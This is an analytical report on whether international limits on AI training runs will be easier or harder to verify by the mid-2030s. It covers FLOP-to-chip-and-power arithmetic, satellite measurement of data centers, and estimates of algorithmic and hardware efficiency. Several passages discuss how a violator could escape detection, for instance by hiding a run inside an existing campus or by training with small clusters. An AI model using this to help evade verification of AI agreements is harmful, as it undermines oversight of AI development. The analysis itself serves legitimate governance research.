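# Frontier-scale and threshold-level AI training runs: which will be easier to detect by the mid-2030s

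## What a training run needs and what an inspector could see of it

Developers train an AI model by running large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The amount of computing used is a rough but useful guide to what the finished model can do, and several governments already use it to decide which models to regulate. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI go further and would have states cap or supervise large training runs wherever they happen. Rival states will not trust each other to comply, so any such agreement needs verification, meaning a way for each party to check on the others.

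The largest training sites are growing to gigawatts of electric power, which makes them easy to find through satellite images, power records and chip sales. Meanwhile, better algorithms and cheaper chips are reducing the equipment needed to reach any fixed level of ability, so a run that once took a campus may later fit into an ordinary building, where it would be harder to detect. Given both trends, it is unclear whether an agreement on AI will be easier or harder to verify in ten years.

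The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10^25.

A frontier-scale run is about as large as the largest of its time. A threshold-level run is just large enough, with the methods of its time, to reach a fixed capability that an agreement treats as dangerous. The two are easy to confuse because a single run is sometimes both, but their sizes change for different reasons. If every developer doubled the size of its runs, the frontier-scale run would double and the threshold-level run would stay the same size. If somebody published a training method twice as efficient, the threshold-level run would halve, but the frontier-scale run might not change, because developers would probably use the saving to train better models.

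When the Biden administration wrote 10^26 FLOP into an executive order in 2023, no model on the market had reached that size. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A 10^26 run was therefore frontier-scale in early 2025 but will be commonplace by 2030 if the projection holds. The number of such models doesn't determine whether a 10^26 run is also threshold-level. That depends on which capability is judged dangerous and how many FLOP are needed to reach it in a given year.

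### From operations to chips and megawatts

FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run. People often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At top speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the size of the run. This example is simplified, because real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of top speed that a run achieves is its utilization.

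Turning the calculation round gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over 100 days, so a 10^25 FLOP run of that length needs roughly 2,900 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other building overhead, they draw about 4 megawatts (MW). For the same run length, each tenfold increase in FLOP requires ten times as many chips and ten times as much power.

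| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s, running for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 2,900 | about 4 MW |
| 10^26 | about 29,000 | about 38 MW |
| 10^27 | about 290,000 | about 380 MW |

These are round numbers. The speed of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the top speed and halves the chip count, and major labs now widely use it for training, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from company reports. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts the draw of a whole data center at roughly twice the rating of its chips, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip would have been as reasonable as 1.3. The 100 days are also a convention, since half as many chips could do the same work in twice the time. Together, these choices might move a row by a factor of about four, which is enough to blur neighbouring rows but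 far too little to confuse the top of the table with the bottom.

Developers also use many kinds of chip, so analysts add up their computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specifications on paper, so actual performance can differ, and it leaves out electricity. The megawatt figures in the table are for a 2023 chip, and the power needed for the same work will usually fall with each new generation.

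### What an outsider can notice

An outsider might notice the purchase of a data center's chips, the power they draw, the heat they give off, the building around them and the people who run them, but cannot observe the FLOP directly.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. At that rate, the chips for a 10^27 run cost around $9 billion. An order of that size is very hard to miss, because a handful of designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. The 2,900 chips for a 10^25 run cost around $90 million, which is a small order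 in this market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world's stock had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents, of which 2,900 chips are about 0.02%. By a later Epoch AI estimate, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of two, which is too imprecise to reveal 2,900 missing chips.

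A training run's electricity use shows up in utility records and in the substations and transformers that supply it. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment and space to house it. A steady load of 380 MW is about what 300,000 American homes use, and a grid operator has to plan for a customer that large well in advance. A load of 4 MW is about what 3,000 homes use. Many factories and ordinary data centers draw as much, so an inspector could learn very little from a load of that size alone.

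The number of experts a run needs does not scale with its power use. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A small run still needs some of them, so this trace should fade more slowly than the physical ones as the equipment shrinks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, rates whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because they depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A smaller project presumably has fewer accomplices.

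### The thresholds in law and in proposals

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the run's compute before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler make both points, but they also call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

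Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This wording was still in place in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones, so classification depends on how a model compares with others as well as on the fixed threshold.

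The 10^25 threshold may change. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Part of the pressure comes from the number of models expected to cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 will have done so by the end of 2028.

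California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Maldonado lists New York and Illinois as having matched it, and notes that California reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses 10^26 operations as one of several criteria, and the ministry in charge is generally deferring fines during 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

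SB 53 still stands as of early December 2026, but its definitions are up for review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency must recommend whether to change them. One criterion is whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims, an approach described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The governor's office wants to tighten this approach, and its recommendations of 18 November include state-set standards, independent testing during training and the authority to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

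A bipartisan House draft threatens SB 53 because it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft is only a proposal, as is the bill in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), which would set a federal definition at the same 10^26 threshold.

MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, offer these figures as examples and concede that the political will is not there yet. By the formula, a 10^24 run takes about 290 H100s and 0.4 MW. A search for large buildings would be unlikely to find a run that small, but the draft does not depend on such a search, because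 it also bars clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at the utilization assumed above would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The laws in force mostly require paperwork and testing from companies that want to sell their models openly, whereas the MIRI draft would have to hold against a state determined to break it. In both settings, it is also somewhat unclear which operations count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% more compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A FLOP threshold matches the threshold-level run only when it is set, because methods improve each year and reach the same capability with less compute.

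### Declared sites, undeclared sites and what a sighting proves

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. The first is to check the computing that a party declares, both whether it trained its models the way it says it did and whether those models have the properties the rules require. The second is to make sure the party has not left out any large computing effort. This covers unexplained activity at known data centers and undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers the party has not reported.

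For both jobs they describe six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident of compliance this way, although the hardware-based layers still need substantial research before they could withstand attempts to evade them. Their scheme is designed for runs that use thousands of chips for several months. A 10^25 run is near the bottom of that range and a 10^24 run is below it, so a treaty drafter cannot expect the same assurance from applying these methods to MIRI's limit.

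Baker and colleagues class satellite images, along with open-source information, as less robust supplements to the six layers. Part of the reason is that detection, or noticing that a site exists, is different from attribution, which means establishing who uses it and for what. A photograph of a large building with rows of cooling units is good evidence of a data center, but it gives almost no indication of whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering questions for the users of an old one, since the same chips can do either. In the MIRI draft, monitoring starts with telling training from use, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips for this, at least at first.

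The main difficulty in detecting a frontier-scale run is therefore finding out what happens inside the campus, since everyone knows where the campus is. If a threshold-level run is in an ordinary building, an inspector may never find the building.

What an inspector has to prove also depends on how the rule is worded. If an agreement limits only the FLOP in a training run, finding 2,900 unreported chips raises suspicion, but someone still has to show what the chips were doing. Under a rule like MIRI's, which bars unmonitored clusters, the chips are themselves the violation. If a party refuses to let inspectors in, Baker and colleagues point out that the other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

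## The case that verification gets easier because the largest sites cannot be hidden

The optimistic case is that cheating at the frontier gets harder to hide as training sites grow. The most capable models need the most computing, and developers concentrate it in ever larger sites that take a year or more to build and change visibly during construction. A state that wanted to break an agreement by training a frontier-scale model would have to start building long before the model was finished, so its rivals would have time to notice and respond.

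Parts of this argument have prominent supporters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, gives five reasons in *Verification of Frontier AI* to build verification around computing power. One, headed "Compute is detectable", is that large-scale AI development needs big clusters of hardware, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. This is a fairly weak claim, since data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is complete. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* rejects the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project because an AI project of this size is much harder to keep secret.

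None of them concludes that verification as a whole is getting easier. That would follow only if the frontier keeps growing and outsiders can measure what they see early enough to act on it.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, the most capable AIs tend to be those trained at the largest scale. The UN board estimates that the computing used for frontier training has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Epoch AI estimates about fivefold a year. Both figures describe frontier-scale runs, not threshold-level ones.

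The sites have grown along with the runs. In August 2024, according to Epoch AI, the AI data center with the most computing capacity was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By late November 2026 it was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has about 1,475,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months.

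Power at the largest sites has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the single-site power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about 2.3 times as much power each year, compared with about 3.3 times as much computing. The gap matches the rate at which AI hardware becomes more energy-efficient, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at roughly 40% a year. Better chips therefore slow the growth in the largest sites' power use, but they have not come close to reversing it.

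Colossus 2 recently became the largest AI data center, with 1,246 MW of IT power (the power available to its computing equipment alone). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. If all of Colossus 2's chips worked on a single run for 100 days at 40% utilization, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifty times the threshold in California's law.

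Developers are already building larger sites. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is already under construction, will reach 2,263 MW in 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in leading AI supercomputers to a 9 GW machine in 2030, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2030 figure deserves less confidence than the Fairwater projection because it is based on a trend and not on a specific site.

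A giant campus helps an inspector most if developers keep each training run at one site. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest run to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. In mid-2026, it projected that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, so a single site could still hold a run of that size. Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for those two years, though it thought this was far from clear. The optimistic case depends on single-site training lasting much longer, unless inspectors learn to add up the parts of a run spread over several sites.

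### How outsiders measure a site

In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a public catalog of the largest AI data centers. It began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing. By 18 November 2026 it had 96 sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map that uses the same data, listed 76 of them that day as operating at least in part and 20 as under construction. By the end of the month the catalog had 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Including cooling and other overhead, the total was 20.4 GW, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City.

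Epoch AI has no right to inspect any of these places and works mostly from public evidence. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story, an existing database or social media. They then buy commercial satellite images and search for permits. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, they look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

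The cooling equipment is the most informative. A rack of modern AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and the operator has to get that heat out of the building. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans, then estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The site's power follows from a short formula:

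IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead term accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW of cooling capacity.

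Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could check its model against other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it tuned the model on the same comparison figures, so the model may be less accurate for an unfamiliar site. The estimates also depend on identifying the equipment correctly. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was far too high for its size.

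In the United States, permits help catch such errors. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often states the number and size of its generators. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, six separate sources put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Records matter even more at New Carlisle, where Amazon's buildings have no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* therefore relies on regulatory filings and other reporting as well as overhead images. The site is one of the two largest AI sites in the world and is easy to see from above, but it is hard to measure that way. An inspector would have more trouble measuring a site with this design in a country that kept its filings private. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical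 as chips draw more power per rack.

Epoch AI estimates that the catalog covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest may be missing for reasons other than concealment, since the catalog mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and those planned to stay below about 100 MW, and its coverage outside the United States is still expanding. Even so, an inspector could not account for all of a country's AI computing with this method alone, and would have the most trouble with sites too small to stand out in images.

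### Huawei's campus at Horinger

China discloses much less about its data centers than the United States does, so a Chinese site is a better test of what an inspector could learn about a rival. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings, but their cooling equipment differs. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling. The roofs in the South zone have many more cooling units. Cottier and Bye inferred that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded it. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the South zone and two in the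 West, with enough cooling for up to 286 MW of IT power.

They then worked out which of the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower at one building. In another image, several cooling fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each. They concluded from these signs that three buildings were operating. Cottier and Bye saw no activity at the fourth and expected it to start by December.

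The 286 MW is what the cooling could support if every rack were full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus's page in the catalog, scales this down using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. That gives 170 MW for the three running buildings, and the fourth will bring the total to 216 MW.

Satellites cannot photograph the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated their number from Huawei's sales. They assumed that chips go into service four months after sale and matched the models on the market to each building's opening date. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. If each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's estimated capacity at the time and is between 5% and 6% of the newer estimate.

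An interval that wide would not show whether Huawei had 60,000 or 120,000 H100-equivalents at the site, but many questions an inspector might ask don't need that precision. At 40% utilization, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Even 36,000, the bottom of the interval, would be enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders could therefore be fairly confident that the campus had enough computing power to exceed California's threshold, even though it is far behind the frontier.

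The study is weaker evidence that outsiders would have found the campus if Huawei had wanted to keep it secret. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, and a local government announced the completion of the fourth building. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs for rivals and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a search of known hubs would miss a site built elsewhere.

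### How much warning construction gives

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first land clearing shown in images or permits. Low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, and show cleared ground and new buildings. Once a building has a roof, the researchers normally allow 150 days for fitting out the interior, and longer if the cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then.

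Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows how quickly a determined company can build. Land clearing began in February 2025 beside an existing building. By September the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and by 19 October the first cluster was running, with 239 MW of IT power. The total reached 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. SpaceX later gave power figures for these clusters in an investor filing, and they agreed with Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment.

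The first part of Colossus 2 took less than eight months, though the company started with an existing building. Colossus 1 reportedly took 122 days. At Horinger, 20 months passed between land clearing and the first building's operation. If a 100-day training run began on the day each site opened, the time from the first visible sign to a finished model would be about 11 months for Colossus 2 and 23 months for Horinger. Either would give other states time to ask questions if they were looking, but the catalog has no high-resolution image of Horinger between June 2025 and March 2026. A government could fill such gaps cheaply, since a recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars.

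That price comes from *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists that compared images with official accounts of two sites. The first was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April statement it gave December 2026 for the initial phase alone.

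FAS allows that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The Ajman images show that an outsider can check a builder's claims stage by stage. But Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas a state breaking an agreement would want to play its progress down.

At the other site, Colossus 1, the dispute was about permits rather than dates. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It won approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Checking compliance was much closer to a treaty inspector's work, because the permits limited the number of visible objects, which anyone could count. The first photographs were taken from a hired aeroplane, which an inspector could not fly over a rival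 state without permission, but FAS believes satellite images would have worked as well.

Both sites were already well known. FAS cautions that analysts may be unable to identify even a very large data center from images unless they know where to look. Epoch AI's experience is a little more encouraging. Its researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and found the site by looking for freshly cleared land and buildings that resembled Amazon's elsewhere. While searching for a Meta campus in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

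A government would have more sources of evidence than a research group does. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest monitoring power grids and off-grid generation for signs of large data centers, and using whistleblowers and interviews. The Abilene campus had about 3,000 workers from many different firms on site in July 2025, and it would be very difficult to keep them all quiet. A serious intelligence service would therefore probably find a new gigawatt campus during construction. The public evidence doesn't prove this, because researchers have so far measured only campuses that somebody had already talked about.

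### Knowing what a site is doing

The main objection to the optimistic case is that detecting a site does not establish who is using it or for what. FAS, which recommends satellite images for future AI agreements, accepts that they do not reveal what the chips are computing. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify its users, because the companies that rent computing capacity often keep the arrangements secret. For example, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself all use Colossus 2, and satellite images cannot show how they divide its capacity.

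Size makes this problem worse. All of Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days at 40% utilization. A real run would take longer, because developers cannot split the work so efficiently among so many chips, but a run that breaks a 10^26 limit could still take up a small part of the site's time while the rest went to answering customers' questions. It would need no new construction, so nobody would get the months of warning that a new campus gives. The optimistic case works best when a violator has to build something first, but many potential violators would not have to, because 76 large sites in the catalog were already running in mid-November 2026.

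Power records might show how heavily a site is being used, but they would rarely reveal the purpose. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, which leaves plenty of room for innocent variation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that power monitoring also needs the utility's cooperation, which an inspector may not get from an adversary.

Supporters of the optimistic case reply that satellites only have to find the large sites and check that a state's list of them is complete. Inspection then takes over, and the state has to account for what happens at each site. According to MIRI, physical inspections and continuous monitoring might confirm that the chips in a data center are unsuitable for large training runs. The UN board describes power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing equipment to report energy use and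 traffic between chips over time, though not the content of the computation. Seals would reveal tampering. The board also describes a simpler system in which a developer gives notice of a large run and the company renting out the chips checks for that notice before granting access.

Daley describes how this might work between the United States and China. Each side would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint body would compare records of chip use with inventories and other evidence. If they did not match, the body could ask for managed access, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. Daley also stresses timing, because a system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". A site the size of Colossus 2 therefore seems to need continuous monitoring rather than occasional visits.

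The reply is sound but incomplete, because it shifts the difficulty to checking the workload, which satellites can't do. A monitor who checks the workload may also learn how fast a rival can mobilise its computing, or which sites serve its military. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of 1963, when seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

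Monitoring built into the chips might reveal less to the inspector, but it is not ready. The UN board reports that expert estimates for such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. MIRI recommends tracking chips ahead of data centers, partly because many data centers don't train AI.

If a state refuses inspection, inspectors can still use images of its large sites to roughly estimate the most training it could do there. They could therefore enforce a limit on the size of a site, with errors like those at Horinger. To enforce a limit on the size of a training run, they would need someone inside the building, or equipment there that both sides trusted.

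## The case that verification gets harder because a fixed capability needs less each year

The pessimistic case is about training runs well below the frontier. Some capabilities would be dangerous regardless of what the best models could do. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be as much of a threat in 2035 as on the day of its release, unless defences had improved. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the resources needed to train such a model. If this continues, the threshold-level run for any such capability will eventually be too small for an inspector to find, however visible the frontier campuses are.

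In *The Closing Window*, written for MIRI, Barnett (2026) argues that falling compute requirements make verification harder in two ways. First, developers become able to train dangerous models on monitored clusters while staying below the compute threshold, so the threshold has to come down. Second, small clusters that nobody monitors become powerful enough to train such models. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card could train one. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips as only "difficult".

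A single missed run could matter a great deal. Barnett notes that a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that if efficiency improves quickly and others can easily copy the methods, then soon after frontier models can help novices make bioweapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

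Critics of compute thresholds often accept the same trend but don't want the restrictions Barnett has in mind. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, points out that every developer already has a reason to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold adds another. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". How soon thresholds fail depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising.

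### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from released models. For each model, they need the release date, a measure of its capabilities and an estimate of its training compute, which companies often keep secret.

The simplest way to estimate how fast the compute requirement is falling is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fit a line through them. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and warns that each line is usually fitted to only a handful of models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, this would mean that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, each year.

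The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training FLOP when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta trained the models in each generation with the same data and methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant, the natural logarithm of FLOP therefore has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77,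 each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, a given capability needs about a sixth as much compute as the year before.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from just 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold annual improvement, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

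*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency at one level of image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the standard figure has been a gain of about threefold a year, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's team studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

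*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the threefold figure to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. But the estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out later stages, such as training the model to reason at length before answering.

Most newer estimates are higher:

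| Estimate | Annual fall in FLOP needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval, later recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Scher, forecast for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

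The Scher in the table is one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) fitted trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025 at a series of capability levels. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. These rates measure catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for an inspector worried about threshold-level runs. Later developers know the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first.

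In the comments on Scher's post, one critic called the method unreliable because its results varied so widely between capability levels, and suspected that newer models were better prepared for the benchmarks. But the critic also thought threefold was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher had predicted a 20-fold fall.

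Some estimates of the rate are lower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price users pay to run models at a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms. That figure is for running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

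Tenfold a year is a reasonable central estimate for catch-up, but threefold and thirtyfold are also consistent with the data. The past rate may also be a poor guide to small runs, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain may depend on developers using more compute.

### Cheaper and more efficient chips

Chips are improving more slowly than algorithms, but their progress is better measured. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then grew by nearly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, provides about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its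 2025 price.

Other estimates of annual gains in energy efficiency are close to Epoch AI's 40%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) reports that the energy per 16-bit operation falls by about 31% a year, a 1.45-fold gain in efficiency. The energy per operation falls by about 42% a year if each chip uses the lowest-precision arithmetic it supports.

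Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply because they affect different parts of the same calculation. A better algorithm reduces the number of FLOP in a run, and a better chip reduces the cost and energy of each one:

annual fall in chip cost = algorithmic gain × gain in performance per dollar

annual fall in power = algorithmic gain × gain in performance per watt

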